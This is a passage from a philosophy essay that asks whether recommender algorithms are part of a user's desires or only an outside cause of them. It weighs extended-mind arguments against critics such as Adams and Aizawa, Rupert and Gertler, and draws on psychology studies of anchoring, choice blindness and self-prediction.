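On the external-cause view, the app caused Nora's taste for Korean thrillers but isn't part of it. A defender of this view can accept almost everything in her story, including that she had no such taste at nine o'clock, that the app gave it to her, and that after three months she may even need the app to keep it going. Similarly, a girl whose father takes her sailing every weekend may grow up wanting to do little else. Her father is largely responsible for that desire, but it is entirely hers. A feed can change someone's wants just as deeply, for better or worse, and they still belong to the user alone.

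Defenders of this position have to explain where the arguments from loops and parity go wrong and give another account of the same facts.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense, in which he explains that the pencil thought two and two make four because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, in which someone infers that an object is part of a person's thinking because the two are closely connected. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it, and the muscle contracts when they release a chemical signal. But nobody thinks that the cells are part of the muscle or that the release is part of the contraction.

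Adams and Aizawa think the conditions on Otto's notebook don't help, because they only describe a tighter coupling. A man might always carry a rock, use it a lot and trust it implicitly without the rock becoming part of his memory. Similarly, Nora has the app on her phone, opens it every evening and relies on its suggestions, but this is all coupling. If we add that the app also responds to her, we have described coupling in both directions. Palermos would answer that continuous mutual interaction is what constitution consists in, which Adams and Aizawa deny.

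A better reply is that the objection misdescribes the argument. Under the parity principle, what an outside thing does matters, as well as how closely it is attached to someone. The rock fails as a memory because it contains nothing that would help anyone find a museum. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, argues that Adams and Aizawa's criticisms do not defeat the case for the extended mind. Boghitoi (2015), in *Extending the Mind Conservatively*, explains that for Clark, what counts is an item's "systemic role" in guiding a person's responses. This seems right, and it turns the charge of fallacy into a warning that closeness is never enough by itself. Peters heeds the warning, since he also relies on parity. But his argument depends on the claim that the app plays the right kind of role, which Adams and Aizawa also dispute.

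### What makes a process mental

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something belongs to a mind depends on its own nature, so we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive. Saying that a process is cognitive if it is coupled to a cognitive agent doesn't help, because we would still have to say what makes the agent cognitive. They admit that psychology has no established theory of this. In an earlier paper, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they propose two conditions.

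One proposed condition for cognition is that it must involve non-derived content. The word "cat" gets its meaning from a convention among English speakers, whereas a thought about a cat needs no convention to be about a cat. The other condition is that cognitive processes follow distinctive causal principles, such as the laws psychologists have found for learning and recall, which tools do not follow.

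Adams and Aizawa think cognition could have occurred outside the body, as digestion does for some spiders, which inject enzymes into their prey. They therefore don't claim that the skull matters in itself. But they say cognition is in fact more like muscle contraction, which stays in the arms when somebody cuts a branch with lopping shears.

Otto's handwriting plainly has derived content, but it is less clear whether a ranking model does. Nobody agreed that a certain pattern of numbers in a trained model would stand for Korean thrillers. Training produced the pattern, and the engineers may not know what it stands for. Adams and Aizawa argue that the contents of brain states can't be conventional because we can't pick out the states to assign them meanings, and something similar is true of much of the inside of a trained model. So Nora's app may satisfy the content condition better than Otto's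 notebook does.

That still wouldn't make anything in the app a desire. If the model's estimate has any content, it is roughly that Nora will probably like this film. Nora's sister could make the same prediction without wanting to see the film or wanting Nora to see it. A defender of the strong form has to say that the estimate plays the role of a desire within the larger system, whatever it would be on its own.

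Adams and Aizawa's account also has a gap, since it doesn't list wanting among its standard cases of cognition, which are learning, remembering, sensing, perceiving and thinking. They assume that the mark of the cognitive differs from the mark of the mental. Working out what one wants is a kind of thinking, so their conditions bear directly on the modest form of the joint-constitution view. But we would need a mark of the mental to decide whether the want itself is jointly constituted.

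Clark tries to refute the content condition with the overlapping circles that people draw to represent sets. The overlap stands for shared members only by convention, yet someone who pictures the circles to solve a problem is certainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention determines what circles on paper mean, while a mental image of them may get its meaning in another way. They add that they never required every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content. This concedes more than it seems to, because Nora's own thoughts supply plenty of non-derived content to the exchange between her and the app, so the condition can't exclude the exchange as a whole.

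The argument therefore depends mostly on the causal condition. Clark replies that notebooks and brains may turn out to belong together at some level of description, perhaps as systems that store, transform and retrieve information, and that nobody should rule this out without empirical research. Adams and Aizawa say that a possibility isn't evidence. They point out that DVD players, radios and digital cameras all process information, but not in the way brains do, which is why brains can recognise faces and handle language and the devices can't. Phones can now do both, so Adams and Aizawa can no longer point to what the devices are unable to do, though they could still say that phones do it by different principles.

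Menary, in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, objects that Adams and Aizawa have no criteria for cognitive representation and no naturalistic theory of what fixes its content. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against both of their objections. Asking for a mark of the cognitive is fair, but until the two sides agree on one, neither can use it to settle whether Nora's app is an outside influence.

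### The same facts at a lower price

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) compares two hypotheses rather than taking up the argument about content. On the extended hypothesis, things outside the body are literally parts of some mental states and processes. On the embedded hypothesis, mental processes take place inside the organism but depend very heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things outside it.

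Suppose a man is in a room with his best friend and wants to say something to her. He could build a detailed mental picture of the room and search it for a match with his memory of her. It is much easier to look for signs of life, since she is the only other living thing there. The room saves him a lot of mental work, but we can explain how without treating it as part of his mind.

Rupert finds the same pattern in a remark by Daniel Dennett. Dennett says that some elderly people manage well at home but not in an institution, because their homes are full of landmarks and reminders that keep their habits of self-care going. Rupert thinks this is a sensible embedded explanation. Dennett then adds that moving these people out of their homes literally separates them from large parts of their minds, and it is hard to see what this adds to the explanation.

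The best case for the strong form is Nora after three months, when she never thinks about thrillers until she opens the app. On the embedded account, she likes tense films and usually opens the app at nine, and the row of thumbnails makes her want to watch one. Without the row, she wouldn't want to. The extended account makes the same predictions about her evenings. For such cases, Rupert appeals to conservatism, the principle that we should keep an established way of describing things unless we gain something by giving it up.

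Rupert also argues that the extended account does worse because inner and outer resources behave differently. He cites experiments on memory. In one, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. They then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried, and have to learn the new couples, such as John and Mary. The old pairs interfere, so people learn the second list more slowly than they would learn a list of new names. Somebody who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this trouble. In another experiment, by Bobrow and Bower, people remembered pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they made up a sentence connecting them than if they read one. Rupert sees no reason to expect this with a notebook, where the pair is equally easy to look up whoever composed the sentence. One could define memory as any sort of access to information, which would cover both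 brains and notebooks, but he thinks a category that broad would explain very little.

None of this is about wanting, so a comparison for wants would need its own evidence. One difference appears even in the invented figures for Nora's first evening, where watching one thriller more than doubled the score of the next. A score based on past engagement tends to rise with use, whereas an appetite usually fades when we satisfy it and comes back later, as hunger does after a large dinner. An operator could add a term that lowers the score after a long session, but the term would be optional, and Nora has no choice about getting tired of things. Rupert similarly observes that interference is unavoidable when we rely on our own memory but optional when we rely on paper.

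Clark answers that an outside part need not behave like an inner one. A notebook that mixed up John's wives would be a bad notebook. Boghitoi cites the philosopher John Sutton, who goes further, saying that outside resources are often valuable because they complement the brain. This is a good answer to the memory experiments, but the more the app is allowed to differ from anything in Nora's head, the less the comparison with her head helps to show that the app is part of her wanting.

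Rupert argues that whether functionalism can count external things as part of the mind depends on who specifies the causal roles. Common-sense roles would exclude them, because it would be bizarre to say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach". Similarly, people who see a row of thumbnails don't say that they have seen their desires. Roles drawn from scientific psychology would exclude notebooks too if its description of memory includes interference patterns, which notebooks lack.

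Rupert also rejects Clark and Chalmers's appeal to simplicity. He thinks describing each step between Otto and his notebook is useful because the steps explain why Otto performs differently from someone who has memorised the same facts. With recommenders, we usually want to know about the separate steps, which are what the app showed Nora, why it ranked that first, and what she did next.

Still, conservatism only decides between theories that otherwise do equally well. Rupert accepts that extended cognition is possible and leaves the question to research. If scientists who treated people and their tools as single systems came to explain more than their colleagues did, he would have to change his mind.

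### What Nora cannot find by looking inward

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, concedes much more to Clark and Chalmers than the other critics do. She agrees that the entries in Otto's notebook play the same role as the beliefs stored in his brain. But she finds it absurd to count the notebook as part of his mind, so she concludes that his stored beliefs aren't part of it either, at least in the sense of "mind" that defines the self. In her view, the only strictly mental states are occurrent ones, the thoughts, sensations and desires that a person is having now.

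One of her reasons is that we ordinarily think each of us has a kind of access to our own mind that nobody else has. Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share a notebook, and each trusts every entry without knowing which of them wrote it. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it holds Ingo's too, and Ingo can find out what Otto believes the same way Otto can, by reading.

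Gertler argues that Otto doesn't even have special knowledge that the beliefs are his. She imagines that someone replaces his notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the wrong street. The copy isn't there long enough to hold any of Otto's beliefs, so if he consults it to find out what he believes, he will get it wrong. He has been assuming all along that the book in front of him plays the right role in his life, and Ingo has to make the same assumption.

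Nora is in a worse position than Otto, who can read his notebook. She can't discover the model's estimate by introspection, and the app doesn't display it. An engineer at the company may be able to look it up, so if the estimate were part of her desire, a stranger could have better access to that desire than she does. She can introspect the wish that arises when the thumbnails appear, and by Gertler's test that wish is hers, whatever caused it.

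Gertler also argues that Otto's notebook affects where he walks only by affecting what he comes to believe as he reads it. If the twin whose notebook said 51st Street had misread his own writing as 53rd, he would have walked to 53rd. Likewise, the model's numbers affect Nora's wishes only through what she sees on the screen.

Her most striking case is Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon is always there, its messages need no decoding, and Elsa can't help accepting them. She even gave it permission, because she wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and mistook it for a virtuous creature. The demon meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, so it seems they must say it is part of her mind. But when Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the demon is exactly the sort of thing she is wondering about. People who ask whether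 an app is making them want things have a similar worry, which would be very odd if the app were part of their wanting.

A drawback of Gertler's position is that while Nora is thinking about her tax return, neither her taste for thrillers nor her love for her children is strictly part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers object that this shrinks the self to a bundle of passing states and threatens its continuity over time. Gertler replies that a person's passing states can belong together because one lasting organism produces them, just as cars belong together because they come from the same factory, though the factory isn't itself a car.

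This may preserve continuity, but it fits poorly with the external-cause view, which says that standing preferences belong to the user alone. Gertler's argument excludes the app from Nora's mind by excluding her standing preferences as well. And if the app regularly helps produce her nine o'clock wish, one may wonder why the "factory" should include only her body.

The introspection test has another problem. If people often have to infer their wants from their own behaviour, as Peters argues, a want can be hidden from introspection even when it is wholly in someone's head. Gertler's argument is convincing about the wish Nora feels at nine o'clock, but much less so about the taste she has on Tuesday afternoon.

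### How far would minds spread?

Rupert raises another worry, using the example of directory assistance. Otto can always call it, he gets through easily, and he believes whatever number the operator gives him. By the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, Otto already has a belief about what each listed person's number is, which is absurd. The condition about past endorsement would rule this out, since Otto has never considered most of those numbers, but Clark and Chalmers are themselves unsure about that condition. It also makes an inner act of consciousness decisive, and Rupert thinks that once we accept that, we may as well call the directory a tool.

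A recommender raises the same problem about desire. The app has, or could compute, a score for thousands of films that Nora has never heard of. Does she already want to see the high-scoring ones? She does not if a desire counts as hers only when she has endorsed it in the past, but that requirement would also rule out nearly everything else the app contributes.

Rupert considers two substitutes. Clark once suggested that the outside resource must be personally tailored to its user. Rupert replies that if Otto were a king who ordered his subjects to compile a telephone directory for his own use, that surely would not give him beliefs about everyone's number. The philosopher William Lycan suggested that the user must have caused the record to exist. Rupert answers that a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke and have no idea what is in it. These replies apply well to recommenders,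 because Nora's profile is tailored to her and she caused it by watching things, but she has never grasped what it contains.

Peters's requirement of a feedback loop works better because it excludes the directory, which doesn't change when Otto uses it. But Boghitoi describes a loop that meets the requirement and still doesn't seem cognitive. Fat tissue releases a hormone called leptin, which signals to the brain how much energy the body has in reserve. Long fasting lowers the leptin level and overfeeding raises it. The level affects how much a person wants to eat, and what she eats then changes the level again. The information is always available, and the brain acts on it automatically. If a mechanism in the brain did the same job by estimating reserves from recent meals and exercise, we would call it cognitive. Yet biologists classify leptin secretion as endocrine, and hardly anyone would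 describe it as thinking.

Leptin is an especially good comparison because its loop helps regulate a desire. A determined defender of parity could say that body fat really is part of wanting to eat, but then being part of a want would be so common that it would tell us little about recommenders. Peters can avoid that conclusion because he requires more than a loop. The exchange must also serve to answer the question "What do I want?", and leptin's does not. The example therefore counts mainly against philosophers who think continuous interaction is sufficient. Boghitoi objects to role-based tests for the extended mind, not to the extended mind itself. He would rather ask whether a new mechanism modifies processes we already count as cognitive.

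Another difficulty is that one ranking model may serve millions of people. Nora and the app influence each other through her own viewing history, but the parameters that turn histories into scores are typically the same for every user. Her forty minutes hardly change the parameters, while the parameters shape everything she sees. If they are part of her wanting, they are part of everyone else's too, and millions of people have wants that overlap in one piece of software. Counting only her history avoids this overlap, but a history is just a list of titles and can't rank anything by itself.

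Defenders of the joint-constitution view can reply that people may share a mechanism without sharing the states it maintains. A bank keeps a million accounts on one computer system, but its customers don't share their money. Nora's part would be her history as the model processes it. In any case, Clark and Chalmers allow minds to overlap, as in their example of an interdependent couple.

The reply deals with the overlap but makes the case of the two Noras harder to answer. The operator need not touch Nora's row of thrillers, because retraining the model on other people's clicks could change what it infers from her history. If the strong form is correct, strangers would then have changed part of what she wants while she slept. Requiring a feedback loop excludes directories and libraries, but including a shared model also includes the many strangers whose clicks train it.

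### Scaffolds, helpful and hostile

Some positions fall in between. In this literature, a scaffold is an outside support for thinking or feeling that need not become part of the person it supports. Heersmink and Sutton (2020) distinguish extended, transactive and scaffolded uses of the web, and treat integration between person and technology as a matter of degree. The term "transactive" comes from research on couples and teams who divide up what they need to remember, so that one person knows the birthdays and another knows where the passports are.

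Treating integration as a matter of degree suits Nora's app, which is highly integrated with her in some respects and barely in others. It responds to her constantly and tailors its suggestions to her, but she can't inspect its workings or correct most of what it records. Somebody who uses it twice a year to find a Christmas film is hardly integrated with it. But a scale doesn't settle when an app stops merely supporting a user and becomes part of her, so anyone who wants a verdict about Nora's taste will still have to draw a line.

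Timms and Spurrett write about hostile scaffolding, which is support that serves someone else's ends. The same row of thumbnails can spare Nora a tedious search and keep her up until one in the morning to improve the operator's retention figures. The idea fits the external-cause view because it allows her to depend deeply on the system while the operator's interests remain separate from hers. It doesn't refute the other view, though, because a part of someone's mind might work against him just as a part of his body can. Peters's Nigel, for example, has an extended bias that does him no good.

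*Scrolling is not Extended Mind-Wandering*, a thesis on TikTok, treats the feed as a worrying outside influence. It rejects the suggestion that idle phone use is a form of mind-wandering that extends into the phone, and describes the app's "For You" page as instilling values, particularly antifeminist ones. The thesis argues that people must reflect on such values at length and with others to endorse or reject them autonomously, and that the page gives them no space to do so. This argument is mainly about endorsement, so it leaves open whether a value that a young man absorbed from a feed without reflection is located entirely in his head.

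### Does a want have a location?

Toon (2020), in *Minds, materials and metaphors*, questions an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that a want has a location. He observes that the extended mind thesis is radical about where mental states are, but is compatible with the traditional view that they are inner representations. He thinks its defenders would do better to become fictionalists about mental states, treating talk of beliefs and desires stored in the mind as a useful pretence, like talk of the sun going down.

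The approach owes something to Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that when we describe someone's mind, we are describing how she acts and is disposed to act, not events in a hidden inner place. On a Rylean view, "Nora wants Korean thrillers" means roughly that she tends to pick them, look forward to them, and grumble when they are missing. Asking whether the want is in her brain or on a server is like asking which part of a runner contains her speed. Toon thinks fictionalism can keep what is right about the extended mind, that people manage much of their lives with notebooks and lists, while avoiding its more problematic consequences.

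Describing only what Nora does with and without the app is an attractive approach to recommenders, but some of the disagreement would remain in different terms. If she picks thrillers only when the app presents them, we would still have to decide whether to say that Nora is disposed to watch thrillers, or only that Nora-with-the-app is. On the external-cause view, we can say that Nora herself has the disposition, just as a sugar lump is soluble even though it needs water to dissolve.

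Belief and desire come apart in the streaming case, so the table takes them separately.

| In the streaming case | Joint-constitution view | External-cause view |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: "I like Korean thrillers" | The exchange with the app is part of how Nora reaches the belief. The app's record could hold part of it only if she relied on the record as Otto relies on his notebook. | The belief is Nora's alone. The app supplies evidence for it. |
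| Desire: wanting to watch one | Modest form: the app is part of working out the desire. Strong form: once the taste depends on the app, the app is part of the taste. | The app causes the desire, and may have to keep prompting it, but the desire is wholly Nora's. |

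## Whether users know what they want before the feed responds

Peters builds his case on people who open a site without knowing what they want, and he says the software doesn't know either. But if Nora doesn't know what she wants, she might have a want she hasn't noticed, or she might not have one yet. If she already has one, the app can help her find it or can change it, but the want exists without the app. Her exchange with the app could settle what she wants only if nothing was settled at nine o'clock. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on both possibilities, but evidence that people don't know their own wants is easy to mistake for evidence that they don't have any.

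### Preferences formed on request

Brown takes the idea that people construct some preferences only when somebody elicits them from the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 work. Suppose the unhappy lawyer in Brown's example felt no particular frustration until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law. Thinking about the question gave her the desire to paint, so in a sense the conversation constructed it. But Brown doesn't think she could have constructed just any desire. She had to draw on facts about herself that predated the conversation, such as whose company she enjoys and what sort of challenge suits her, and it would be strange to try to become someone suited to pursuits she naturally avoids.

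A number that people happen to see can also affect their answers. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people to estimate, for example, how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The random number affected the estimates. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from the number and don't move far enough away from it. Unlike questions about the United Nations, "How much did you like that?" has no right answer, so the effect might not carry over to preferences.

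Adomavicius and colleagues tested this with an episode of a little-known sitcom. They analysed ratings from 206 people who had never seen it. One group watched the episode and rated it from one to five stars. Everyone else also saw an invented "system rating" of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, some before the episode and some after it. Some of them read that "our recommender system" expected them to give that rating, while others read that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. In two further experiments, the researchers used jokes instead of television and raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions.

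*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports that viewers' ratings moved towards the rating the system displayed, in proportion to how far that rating had been distorted. The effect also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. This counts against a purely numerical effect, like that of a number from a wheel of fortune, and suggests that viewers treated the displayed rating partly as information about themselves.

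The same group then ran three experiments asking 169 college students how much they would pay for songs (researchers' own account, reproduced in Low 2018). In the first, the students believed that the star ratings were based on their past preferences, but the researchers had assigned the ratings at random. Each extra star raised the amount a student would pay for a song by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School.

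In an older experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues discuss, predicted ratings seem to have changed what people reported rather than what they liked. People were asked to rate films they had already rated. With no prediction on the screen, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, their new rating moved in the same direction. They were rating the films from memory, so the prediction can hardly have affected how much they had enjoyed them at the time. Similarly, a rating shown after a comedy ends can't change how funny the jokes seemed during the film, although it may change what the viewer makes of the experience.

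Experiments with songs come closer to showing that recommendations change what people like. In the last experiment in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, students had to listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, and the recommendations still influenced them, so they weren't just using the star ratings as a substitute for hearing the music. But a price is still a self-report, and someone unsure whether a song is worth 80 cents or a dollar can follow the rating without enjoying the song any more. In a different experiment, people spent real money on songs and could explore them at leisure, and star ratings and recommendations had no influence. Sales became unequal once exploring took slightly more effort.

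The safest reading is that displayed ratings change the ratings users report, and that nobody has shown from these reports alone that displayed ratings change how much users like the items. A changed report still affects later recommendations, because the recommender takes it as input. If Nora gives a mediocre film four stars because the app predicted four, the app records a correct prediction and recommends more films like it. She and the app have then jointly produced what the app treats as evidence of her taste, but this supports the joint-constitution view less than it may seem to. If the four stars misstate how much she liked the film, there must be a fact about how much she liked it.

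### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Peters's premise that people learn what they want by interpreting themselves draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011). People doing this often confabulate, meaning they sincerely give a false account of their own minds.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

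Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Unlimited time helped a little, but even with it, participants comparing quite dissimilar faces immediately caught no more than 27 per cent of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

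The participants then explained choices they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some could only have been about the substituted face, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde, while others could only have been about the original, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out participants being afraid to say that something odd was going on.

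Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose famous 1977 article examined people's reports about their own mental processes. Earlier research could detect gaps between choices and explanations in group averages, whereas the card trick reveals them in one person on one occasion. The same laboratory later found the effect with jam and tea as well as faces. People noticed no more than a third of the switched samples overall, and no more than half even when the pairs were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Because the original team ran this study, it is better evidence that the effect extends beyond faces than that other researchers can reproduce it.

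The participants did have preferences, since they chose before the experimenter swapped anything. They also occasionally praised a smile that was missing from the face they were then shown, so something of the original choice survived. The trick shows that a slight preference between two strangers can leave so little trace that people will defend the opposite choice. Few people would expect the swap to work if one of the faces were their spouse's. Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that people can form very specific and detailed intentions.

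Suppose Nora had pressed one thriller and the app had started another. On this evidence, she might well have watched it and later told a friend why she had wanted to see it. That supports Peters's claim that users interpret their own behaviour, but it creates a problem for his next step, in which the user concludes that she wants the film she settles on. If she would say the same, just as confidently, about a film she hadn't picked, the exchange with the app may leave her with a firm opinion about what she wants but little knowledge of it. Inaccurate mindreading still counts as mindreading, though, and Peters needs only that she attributes the desire to herself.

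### Nora against the machine

If people know themselves this poorly, a recommender ought to be better at judging what they will like. Some earlier evidence supports this. In one experiment, people predicted their own reaction to something more accurately when they heard how a stranger had reacted to it than when they were given a description of it. Recommenders rely on other people's reactions in much the same way. They have also predicted which jokes a person would find funny more accurately than that person's friends and family did. Those friends and family were predicting someone else's taste, whereas *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared recommenders with people predicting their own.

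The data come from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a laboratory at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed members the name of a film on its homepage and asked whether they had seen it. Those who hadn't could say how they expected to rate it, from half a star to five, and how sure they were. Members ignored 98.8 per cent of the three million prompts. The remaining prompts produced 26,020 guesses about films members said they hadn't seen. Of these, 551 guesses, from 277 members, could be compared with a rating the same member gave the film at least a day later. The median gap between guess and rating was 58 days.

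Chen and colleagues treat a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously this member rates films, τ is how well the film suits this member, and ε is chance, such as the member's mood that evening. With invented numbers, a film with an appeal of 3.4 that suits Nora well might get 3.4 + 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 4.0 stars. Nobody can predict ε. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate q and μ well, but it can estimate τ only from tastes that Nora's ratings have already revealed. Nora also knows whether the trailer interested her, and whether she loves the director even though she has never rated his films.

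The researchers compared members' guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of three systems they built, training the underlying models on up to 33 million ratings. The first, matrix factorisation, describes each member and each film with a list of numbers and estimates the match from the two lists. The second, an item-neighbourhood model, uses the member's ratings of the most similar films. The third, the stack, combines all the machine forecasts with other facts about the film and the member. The systems used every rating the member had made before the guess, since leaving out recent ratings made the systems look much worse.

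| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Average miss, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stack | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. The last column shows how often the forecaster correctly ordered two films that a member later rated differently. Random guessing would be right half the time. This column covers only 77 members, and the differences between the members and the three trained systems are small enough to be due to chance. The members' lead is clearer in the other two columns.

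The members' advantage remained after Chen and colleagues subtracted what the film's and the member's averages could explain, so it didn't come just from knowing which films are good or how generous they are. The member's guess correlated 0.63 with what remained of the rating, against 0.47 for the best machine. Adding the guess to all the machine information cut the squared error by 26 per cent, but the machine information didn't detectably improve on the guess alone.

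Members may have made their own predictions come true. Somebody who has predicted four stars may later give four stars out of consistency, much as viewers' ratings drifted towards the number on the screen. Chen and colleagues address this with 238 cases in which members said they hadn't seen a film that they had in fact rated at least a month, and typically about four years, before. Their guesses correlated 0.67 with those old ratings, which the guesses can't have influenced. These members had apparently forgotten the film but kept their taste. On these mostly old and popular films, however, the algorithms did as well or better, at 0.69 to 0.73.

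The study has other limits. The 551 guesses are about 2 per cent of the total, and they come from enthusiasts who chose to answer the prompt, watch the film and rate it. People rarely watch what they expect to dislike, so the sample leans towards films that members expected to like. Chen and colleagues reweighted the results to correct for this, and the members still did better than the systems, but reweighting can't correct for differences that the data don't record. For ratings made at least 90 days after the guess, the trained systems ranked films better than the members did, although only 27 members had enough such ratings to be included. The systems were standard ones, without the deep-learning or language models that a large platform might use now.

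Peters's claim that neither party knows what the user wants is therefore too strong. Before the exchange begins, a user can often predict fairly well how much she would like a particular film. The recommender can also predict this to some extent, though usually less accurately than she can.

But the prompt asked about a named film, and Nora's question at nine o'clock was "What do I want to watch?" Someone who judges films well may still struggle to think of one. In 445 of the 551 cases, the film came from the hundred that MovieLens ranked highest for the member. So the result fits a division of labour in which software narrows thousands of films to a few and the person knows which she would enjoy once she sees them. Liking a film is also different from wanting to watch it. Nora can be certain that she would give a three-hour war film five stars and still not want to watch it on a Tuesday.

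The study also clarifies what a constructed preference is. Many members had presumably formed no opinion of the film until they were prompted for one, so they may have constructed their guesses on the spot. The guesses still agreed fairly closely with ratings given weeks later, so whatever the members based them on must have existed beforehand and lasted.

### Learning about oneself from a feed

Nora soon finds out whether the guess about a film was right. But people also draw conclusions from their feeds about much larger matters. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men has played little part in his life. Then he notices how much of his feed seems to be for LGBTQ+ people and concludes that his online behavior must resemble theirs. He begins to want to present himself as a member of that community and to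 explore his bisexuality.

Brown reports that Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist.

Brown's third case, also invented, is Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills up with material for conservative Muslim women, which annoys her. She decides that she must still be behaving like a conservative, so she sees more of her progressive friends and less of her relatives.

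Hao already knew that he was attracted to men, so the feed only brought the attraction to his attention and neither found nor made it. His wish to explore it is new, and he formed it by thinking about what he saw in the feed.

House describes a discovery, which suggests that the attraction existed before her viewing revealed it. This is hard to establish because her clicks and the feed influenced each other. A few idle clicks could have brought a few such series, which led to more clicks and more series, until the feed seemed to reveal something about her. Crushes from years earlier that she had never recognised as crushes would be good evidence that the attraction was already there, whereas an interest that began with the programmes would suggest that they helped create it.

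Farah's new determination was clearly created rather than discovered, and it may rest on a mistake. Brown points out that the app may be showing her conservative material only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she is struggling against a side of herself that doesn't exist. Hao may be mistaken too, if he lives in the Castro in San Francisco and the app chose his content based on his address. But Hao already knew about his attraction from his own experience, so a mistake would harm him less. Neither of them can check, because the app doesn't explain its choices.

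The philosopher Casey Doyle (2024) objects to learning about oneself from an algorithm's predictions. Doyle's example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that predicts its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. Doyle finds something wrong with telling a friend that you are angry on the basis of the band's reading. Such algorithms infer what is probably true of one person from what is true of a group, as insurers do. But Doyle argues that what a person believes, wants and intends is up to her, so someone who takes the answer from an algorithm has given up deciding for herself.

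Brown replies that Hao and House used their feeds only to raise questions, such as "Could I be bisexual?", which they then answered themselves. Doyle accepts that the argument covers only pure deference, in which someone takes the algorithm's output at face value instead of weighing it with her other evidence. Brown adds that reasoning from groups can be sensible even about oneself. For example, a person wondering whether to have a child has good reason to find out how parenthood has suited people like her.

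This reply works for the cases Brown describes. Doyle's objection also applies better to some wants than to others. Whom House finds attractive isn't up to her in the way her plans are. If she had deferred to Netflix about it, she would have risked being wrong, but she wouldn't have handed over a decision. Whether Hao should act on his attraction is up to him, so there was no answer for the feed to detect until he decided.

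### From horror films to a film for tonight

Suppose Nora has hated horror films since she was twelve. The app may take weeks to learn this from what she skips, and it might eventually weaken her aversion. But she knew she hated horror before she installed the app, so the two aren't working that out together. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people know their strong likes and dislikes well. Films that members expected to rate at half a star averaged 0.7, and films they expected to rate at five averaged 4.5. The recommender systems rarely predicted such extreme ratings. There is less evidence about aversions than about favourites, because few members watched and rated films they expected to hate, but it points the same way.

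A taste like the one House describes is harder to classify. If she was attracted to women all along, the want was settled before she knew about it, and the feed could only find it. This rules out the strong form of the joint-constitution view for that want, at least at the time she discovered it. The modest form survives because the feed may still have been part of the search for a want that already existed.

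Nora's film for tonight fits Peters's premise best. At nine o'clock she had no title in mind, several would have pleased her about equally, and not much depended on the choice. Under these same conditions, a number on a screen or a film's place in a row can sway a decision. But she wanted something tense, didn't want horror, and had to be up at seven. The app helped her choose among the films that remained, but had no part in settling any of those constraints.

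## Whether the algorithm tracks wants or only behaviour

Nora's app records only what she does with it, so it has no information that she has to be up at seven. If she decides on Monday to stop watching television after eleven, nothing changes in the app until she starts switching it off.

Under the parity principle, the app is part of Nora's wanting only if it does what something in her head would otherwise do. A desire has many connections to the rest of a person's mind. Nora's desire for another episode weakens when she remembers the alarm clock, and it may vanish if a friend tells her how the series ends. She can also decide that she would rather not have the desire. A component that predicts clicks for the operator's benefit has few of these connections. It could still follow her wants closely, but no more closely than her behaviour does.

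### Twelve seconds of video

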